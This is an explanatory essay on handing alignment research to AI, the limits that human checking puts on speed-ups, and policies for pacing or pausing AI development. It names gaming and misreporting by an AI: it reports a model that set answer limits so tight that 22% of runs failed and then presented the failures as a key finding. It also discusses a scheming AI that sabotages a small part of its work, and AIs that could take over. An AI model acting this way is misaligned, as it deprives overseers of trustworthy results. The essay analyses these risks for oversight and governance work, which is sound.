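If the design worked, researchers would no longer have to fear that the assistant was secretly working against them. It would also help with one of the problems that Bowkis and colleagues raise, since an AI that reports its uncertainty honestly should be less prone to overconfident safety assessments. But they already assume that the assistants aren't scheming, so most of their argument applies to a Scientist AI as well. If researchers ask how likely a new model is to seize power when it gets the chance, they will get a probability but have no safe way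 to check whether it is accurate. If they acted on it anyway, they would be deferring to an AI, even though the AI had no goals of its own.

Somebody also has to build a Scientist AI and make it useful enough to compete with agents. Otherwise companies would ignore it in favour of a more profitable system. Using it as a guardrail partly solves this problem, because it could make agents safer without replacing them.

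### How checking limits speed

Even if people checked perfectly, they would still take time over it. Suppose that AI does a share p of the research and works a times as fast as people, who do the rest at their usual speed. A project that used to take a year now takes (1 − p) years of human work and p/a years of AI work. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/a)**

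which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work at 100 times human speed, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 years, so research goes about 9 times faster. Making the AI faster barely helps. An AI that finished its share instantly would raise the speed-up only to 10, because people would still need a tenth of a year for theirs.

| Share of the work left to people | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast | Limit, however fast the AI |
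|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2% | 83 | 334 | 500 |

For research to go 100 times faster, people would have to do less than 1% of the work. Their share includes choosing what to study, reading results and checking them, so a team that used to spend a year on a project would have to spend less than four days on all of it.

The time people spend checking AI's work can greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI does everything except the checking, and checking a piece of work takes people a tenth as long as doing it, the speed-up is less than 10 times. If people also do a tenth of the original work themselves and check the rest at the same rate, the speed-up falls to about 5 times. If understanding a piece of research well enough to check it takes as long as doing it, AI saves no time.

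This arithmetic fits a guess in the LessWrong diagram of Greenblatt's argument that, with good oversight methods, AI might speed up hard conceptual research by 10 times but not by 100. A speedup of 10 times would mean that people can check such work in roughly a tenth of the time it would take to do it. Nobody has measured this, and the true figure will differ a lot between checking a proof and checking a judgment about scheming.

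If the guess is right, supervised assistance falls well short of the 100- to 500-fold speedup that a three-month deadline would require. It would still help greatly if there were more time. The same 25 to 125 years of progress would take 2.5 to 12.5 years at ten times the normal speed. A delay of about a decade, which looked like the bare minimum for people working alone, would then be enough in all but the hardest cases.

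A company could try to get around the limit by hiring more reviewers, though somebody would have to train them and they would have to agree with one another. It could also check a random tenth of the work, which would give a good estimate of how common ordinary mistakes are. But a single serious error in the unchecked work might be enough to cause a disaster, and a scheming AI could behave well in most of its work and sabotage only a small part.

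Alternatively, AIs could do much of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports progress on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less solved the benchmark fifteen months later. A reviewer with an AI that can rerun any experiment has much less to do. But an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that did the research, and people who accept its verdict on work they can't assess are deferring to it.

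The formula assumes that AI and people take turns, but people can often check one result while AI produces the next. It also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a sensible team would shift towards projects where AI helps most. On the other hand, it leaves out the time experiments take to run. Some take weeks on the available chips no matter who designed them, and that wait limits the speed-up just as human work does.

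### How much of the research does AI do now?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. That figure can't be used as p in the formula. If AI did 26% of the work and nothing else changed, research could speed up by at most 35%, but Claude also helps with projects that people lead, and people spend time supervising the ones Claude leads.

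Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the company's August risk report, which said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a higher estimate. Anthropic staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research output didn't necessarily grow as much, because coding is only part of the job. But Kwa calculates that, if the code was as good as before and no wordier, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him.

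Both could be right, since researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Either way, writing code eight times faster has not made research eight times faster, which is consistent with the formula. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

These figures measure how much AI does. Measurements of how well it does research depend heavily on whether the task is easy to check.

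*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of what researchers call "taste", the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, including how to make a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the score. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (with a wide margin of error, from 1.15 to 4.37 times), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

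The models' efficiency in reaching a given result has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results, regardless of computing time, have improved much more slowly, taking more than 14 months to double, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that give quick feedback and have solutions that are easy to verify, and supervised assistance should work best under those conditions.

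Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a harder kind of judgment in *TASTE*, a test with a confusingly similar name. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree on 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, and nearly all the models scored so close to 50% that they could have been guessing.

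Before they discussed the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments the researchers were highly confident in. Leaving out the close calls as well raised it to 77%. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but others were about whether a technique would work. People who disagree this much about which research is worth doing are not in a strong position to check an AI's choices, and a model whose choices differed from theirs would not necessarily be wrong.

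Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This suggests the weakness in judgment may not last. Baig and colleagues also think future models could close the gap they found.

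The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results as they would an employee's. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

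An alert reviewer would catch that mistake, but only by taking the time to look into how the experiment worked. Hong and colleagues point out that someone still has to find and fix every error in work that is 65% right. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any plan in which AIs do the checking.

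These limits may also be why current systems are safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

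If they are right, a company can't take a safe record with today's assistants as proof that its supervision works, because that supervision hasn't yet been tested on an AI that could do great harm by getting past it. Such a test may come soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

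### How assistance can turn into deference

A company could hand alignment research to AI gradually, without ever deciding to. Reviewers might start by reading every line of an AI assistant's code. After some months without finding anything serious, they read only the summary and a few samples. The assistant gets faster, the queue grows, and a manager asks why approvals take so long. Eventually the reviewers approve whatever the assistant recommends unless something looks very odd. The company's rules still require human approval, but that approval has gradually become meaningless.

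If an AI works 100 times as fast as people, cutting the human share of the work from 50% to 10% raises the overall speed-up from 2 times to 9 times. Cutting it further to 1% raises the speed-up to 50 times. The last few checks therefore slow the work the most, and a company under pressure from a rival will be most tempted to drop them just as its AIs are becoming most capable.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that passing research to nearly human-level AIs might seem to go well at first, which would make it easy to become complacent. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to set the goals and make the important judgments early on, but later to act more like a funding body that reads reports from its grants and decides where the money goes next. A funding body can have real power, but it usually depends on the researchers to tell it what they found.

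Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that people naturally keep important work for themselves. However, it doesn't show that they failed to check the results, and most of them were presumably not doing safety research.

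*Types of Handoff to AIs*, by Kokotajlo and his research group, the AI Futures Project, predicts that people will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. That could lead to a "worst of both worlds" period. AIs would control their own data centres and improve themselves, so they could take over if they wanted to. Yet people would still insist on approving decisions that the AIs could make better and faster, and would mostly get in the way. The group isn't confident about this, partly because there can be good reasons to trust an AI's honesty but not its goals.

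Supervised assistance could easily lead to handing off trust, because checking every result doesn't limit what the assistants can do. Onni thought it unlikely that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing off trust. If so, a company that wants to avoid doing it by accident needs to keep asking what its AIs could do if they turned against it, as well as who signs off on their work.

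A good reply to the worry about drift is that people can set the limits of partial deference one task at a time, as Redwood Research's Greenblatt and Stastny suggest. Epoch did something like this with simple charts. After finding that Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, it partly automated that step and left the others to its staff. An alignment team could likewise hand over each task only when it had evidence of how well AI does that task. For instance, it could let AIs write all the code for its experiments and keep the final safety assessment for people.

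Human checking works best when tasks are separate and mistakes in one don't spread to the others. A bad chart, for example, is easy to spot and does little damage. In alignment research, the people who write the final assessment depend on hundreds of choices the AIs made in designing and reporting the experiments. They may think they are making the important decision, although the AIs have largely settled it by choosing which evidence those people see.

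Partial deference is also hard to maintain. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that refusing to defer will become less competitive as AIs improve, and they plan to move to full deference once the AIs are good enough. A developer that wants to stop at partial deference would need enough time to accept slower research and a way to notice when its checks stop working. For example, it could regularly plant errors in the AIs' work and slow the research whenever reviewers began to miss them.

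## What does slowing down achieve when one company or country does it?

Supervised assistance can go only as fast as people can check the work, so it needs more time than a developer with a close rival is likely to have. A developer could gain time by slowing down, or a government could make every developer in its country slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, an approach people in the field now call "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, uses the word to mean choosing how fast AI development proceeds rather than halting it, and complains that nobody knows what it would involve in practice.

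### How fast is AI advancing?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best public estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

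METR calls the estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can do little to settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

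METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and that those chips deserve part of the credit. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which

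**speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45**

Labour here includes both people and AIs. If a company doubles both its labour and its computing, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would multiply progress by only 1.46. The disagreement matters for policy because limiting chips will slow a company more if much of its speed comes from them.

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward because of METR's figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This roughly matches METR's numbers, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. All of the forecasters now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers entirely in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be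 able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers entirely before 2029.

These dates are uncertain. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance, and the forecasters couldn't establish why the model was wrong. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves much more slowly at hard-to-check research judgments than at judgments it can test. That change moves the automation of white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The assumption has some support, since AI models have recently done far better on research tasks with quick feedback than at choosing between research proposals.

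### Delaying a training run

The simplest way to slow down is to start training the next model later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

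The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's delay of a training run to have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model puts the median effect at only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models and use what they discover in the run that starts in January. The chips meant for the run can also do other work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between runs and would spend the time on later stages of training. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the company used such a public promise as cover for racing ahead.

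Two or three days is a fair estimate of the time gained, but the delay could have other benefits. If Anthropic spends the six weeks on security, its next model will be harder to steal. Dearnaley, commenting on the same post, pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which could help long after January.

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says frontier training now runs without live internet access. Because the second pause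 followed a particular failure, it is better evidence that a company can stop when something goes wrong than that it will slow down beforehand. Still, both companies paused important work for weeks even though no law required it.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a set time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the loop in which each generation of AI speeds up research on the next. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified government agency could increase substantially. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier.

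*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how such a delay could work. A developer would regularly save copies of a model during training and send an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of each copy's exact weights. The developer could use each copy only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one copy early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

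Her rule lets the developer keep training while it waits. If the developer had to stop training, it would have a reason to save fewer copies for testing, and its researchers would keep inventing better methods, which it could apply all at once when training resumed. That would make the next jump in ability larger.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that developers should release each model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Millions of users would probably find faults that a company's own testers miss. They could also misuse the model, so his proposal suits a model whose main danger is that it might help build something worse.

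The modelled delays are longer than for the postponed training run, but still short:

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
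| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians and are very uncertain. For the longer wait, he makes the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He assumes that the 14-day wait stays in force throughout the rapid acceleration, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

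Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the gains are small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. For example, suppose AI improvements double the speed of research every year. A developer that has to use a model 60 days out of date would then work about 11% more slowly than it could with the newest model, and one using a model 14 days out of date would be less than 3% slower.

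A wait of fixed length slows research more as progress accelerates. If research speed doubled every four months, a 60-day wait would slow research by about 29%. Each slower month also delays every later model, so the delays add up. As a result, a 60-day rule can delay superintelligence by four months, and the modelled delays are longer for later milestones.

The two analyses agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so any mistake in how it treats AI's contribution to research would affect both sets of figures. The estimated delays may be more reliable than the dates, since an error that moves every milestone by a year could leave the gap between the slowed and unslowed paths much the same. The delays would change if a new AI model were a huge leap over the previous one, because going without it would then slow a developer much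 more.

Amodei wrote in his first essay on pacing that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thinks the sensible thing is to stop, and that a 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85. The comparison is fair if nobody knows where the edge is. A wait that gave people a good chance to spot the edge first would make it less fair, but two weeks is a short time to test a model for scheming.

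### Limits on research computing

A larger delay would probably require taking chips away from capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies cap the share of their computing spent on this research and use the rest for work such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration driven by AI improving AI. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AIs from taking over, and they want governments to use that time to arrange a longer delay.

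Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would slow progress. The example company in the proposal uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% would leave this research with 23% of its former computing. If the amount of research labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about half its former speed. But AI systems that do research also need chips, and their use counts towards the cap. If labour fell as much as computing did, progress would fall to 23% of its former speed. The actual figure should be somewhere in between, because the cap would not limit the labour of human researchers.

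The company would also keep buying chips. In ronbodkin's model, computing grows by about 180% a year, nearly tripling. At that rate, the capped company would return to its previous level of research computing after about 17 months. That delay in one of the two inputs to research makes Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year look plausible. A regulator who wanted to keep progress slow would have to keep lowering the cap.

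Somebody has to check how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen describe how this might work on their website for the proposal. Each company would log every job it ran, how long it took and who started it. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. The published report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not classed as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

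Deciding what counts towards the cap would be especially hard for alignment research. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. A method that makes a model follow its users' intentions more closely also makes it a better product, so a strict auditor would count research on that method, while a lenient one would let companies use such research to get around the cap.

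Waiting periods need much the same checks. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break nearly any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. An auditor has to know both when a model finished training and whether a distant data centre is using it to design the next one.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that caps on AI R&D compute take effect immediately, while waiting periods before deployment do more in the long run. They judge caps to be similarly good or slightly better overall, and would ideally combine the two. They also discuss a freeze, which would bar developers from using any model above a set level of capability for AI research. A freeze would avoid the main weakness of a waiting period, which is that the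 model in use keeps getting better. Human researchers and models below the limit could still make progress.

One economic model suggests that what a company does with its chips matters more than how far it slows down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking chips for safety research from customers with taking them from capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is assumed to be 75%, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51%. If it is assumed to be 25%, the same move cuts it to 14%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

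Gan's result is a useful warning about the example in Larsen and Dean's proposal, which raises the customers' share from 19% to 51% but the share for safety and other non-capabilities research only from 4% to 11%. The result applies less to long slowdowns, because his model sets a deadline for every advance in capabilities. Gan also assumes that more chips produce more safety knowledge. That holds if experiments are the bottleneck or if AIs do the research, but more chips won't help much if safety depends on judgments that only people can make.

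### Thresholds tied to safety evidence

A third approach lets developers go at any speed until a model reaches some dangerous level of ability. They would then have to stop training or deploying such models until they could show that their safety and security had improved enough. Amodei favours such rules. They have a clear advantage over a waiting period or a cap because the length of the delay depends on whether the problem has been solved. A 60-day wait ends after 60 days even if the tests found something alarming.

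The drawback is that somebody has to judge the evidence. Lifland supports giving government the power to block dangerous models, but says that contested judgment calls seem impossible to avoid because the science of risk assessment is so immature. For now he prefers caps on computing. A mistaken judgment could let a dangerous model through with no delay, and a company under commercial pressure would argue for approving it. Bowkis and colleagues raised the same problem for automated alignment.

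Measuring capability is hard too. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

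METR's central estimate of the speedup is almost exactly the twofold threshold in Anthropic's policy, but its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Tadepalli doubts that AI is the main cause of the speedup. If a law had required Anthropic to stop at that threshold, the company could have found a credible analysis that put it below the threshold and continued. To prevent this, the law would have to leave a wide margin for error, or impose a delay automatically unless the developer could show that it was still below the threshold.

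### Should one developer stop?

A developer could also stop building more capable models and let others overtake it. Amodei says stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a leading company has more influence over how others behave, since rivals copy practices that attract customers and staff.

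Dearnaley defends this position with a calculation. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic develops AI quickly, and only a 60% chance when someone else does, he says that stopping alone is a bad bet. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument also assumes that Anthropic would get there first if it carried on. If it had only an even chance of doing so, continuing would give a 70% chance of a good outcome, and stopping would lower that chance by 10 percentage points instead of 20.

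The other assumption is that nobody would follow Anthropic's example if it stopped. Suppose instead that stopping might lead to a general slowdown, which would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. In an even race, stopping would be the better choice if it had more than about a 29% chance of producing that slowdown. If Anthropic were certain to win the race, that chance would have to be more than 57%. Nobody knows the real chance. It is probably higher for a leading company than for a small one, and higher if the company announces in advance what would make it start again.

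*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) questions the argument from influence, arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence itself in order to set a good example. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still set an example, though a less powerful one. If so, a developer that let itself be overtaken would keep some of its influence. It could continue studying its existing models and publish what it learned, but it would have no say in how its rivals trained the most capable models.

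The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, as an opening move that would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. American officials would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the group's Plan A. Only if that failed, and China seemed determined to race regardless, would American companies resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. Leicht objects that stopping and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, and this is the main danger if China doesn't respond to the pause.

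Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rarely mentions international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The rough estimates for human research and supervised assistance mostly support his view. A developer that expected alignment to be much easier could reasonably settle for a shorter delay.

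Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has also called for a pause. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he wants it to last until alignment and security are much better. Security matters because a rival could use stolen work to catch up while a company slows down. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the weights.

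Such a pause would have to cover research on algorithms as well as large training runs to achieve much. Otherwise companies would keep finding cheaper ways to train powerful models, as Anthropic can during its six-week delay, and the jump in capability when training resumed would be larger. New algorithms are also easy to steal, since a few pages of notes may be enough to describe one. Halting that research until a company can protect both its weights and its ideas would solve this problem, but the halt would be much harder to verify than an idle data centre, because people can come up with new algorithms without using chips.

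### How far can one country slow down?

If a government slows every company in the country, no domestic rival can take advantage of the slowdown. This removes the most immediate obstacle to slowing down, since American companies are closer to one another in capability than to their Chinese competitors. Foreign rivals can still gain ground, however. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is a rough limit on how long the United States could stop completely before Chinese companies caught up, assuming nothing the United States did affected their speed.

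*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, by giving them weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Distilling a model means training another one on its answers. Dearnaley, however, believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result. If he is right, America has a longer lead than before, but slowing down would hold China back less, because its companies can already copy less.

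Counting the lead in months may also understate it. Parrack (2026) says in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is its AI computing power, about nine times China's. As AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers, so the country with more chips could speed up again if it had to. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies split the country's total evenly, each would have only a little over twice as much as a single Chinese project. The argument also depends on export controls that keep advanced chips out of China, and on the United States noticing in time that its lead was shrinking.

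In July 2026 over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. As Lifland and colleagues quote it, the letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is more cautious than asking for a slowdown now, but it is evidence that many employees don't think their companies can control the pace alone.

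### Who would do the research in the extra time?

A company that slows down could still hand alignment research to AI. Amodei's waiting period restricts what a new model may do for capabilities, so a company could use the model for alignment research the day it finished training. That might be a good use of it, since alignment would get the best AI before capabilities did. But that is also when people would know least about whether the model was scheming. Under annawang's stricter rule, the company could use the model only for safety testing until the wait was over.

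A cap on research computing leaves the same choice open. Suppose a country gains a year. Its researchers could make a year of progress at today's pace, or perhaps ten years of progress with supervised AI assistance. Its companies could also spend the year preparing AIs to take over the research, then hand it to them at the end. Lifland says that AI companies have nebulous plans to use AI to speed up their safety work. The slowdown would be the same length in all three cases, but only the third would involve a handoff.

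ronbodkin's discussion of pacing suggests one kind of slowdown that would settle the matter, which is to require people to understand the research and take responsibility for it. Progress would then slow to the speed at which they could do so. Such a rule would need auditors who could tell real understanding from a signature, and a company that kept it honestly would be at a disadvantage against any rival, at home or abroad, that didn't.

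## What would an international pause involve, and what could go wrong with it?

A country that slows down alone can do so only until foreign developers catch up. An international pause would bind those developers too, so it could last much longer. Researchers have worked out two proposals for such a pause in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

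Both proposals start with an agreement between the United States and China. But Scher and colleagues think a pause by those two alone would probably last only a couple of years before another country caught up, so they want nearly every country to join.

### The MIRI agreement

The agreement would limit training by the amount of arithmetic it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

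| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit on training compute is lower than what developers already use. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using models that existed before the treaty, and its technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

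Each country would have 120 days to find every group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. The 16-chip threshold fits the training limits, because a group that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared facility.

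Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the owner had described it truthfully. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. One promising method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than inference (running a finished model), so slow connections would allow inference but prevent large-scale training. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference.

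The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. To enforce this, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on banned topics, track their jobs, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum.

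A country that found someone breaking the rules would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The same measures would apply to countries outside the agreement.

The proposed pause has no end date and might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to build it. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

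### Plan A

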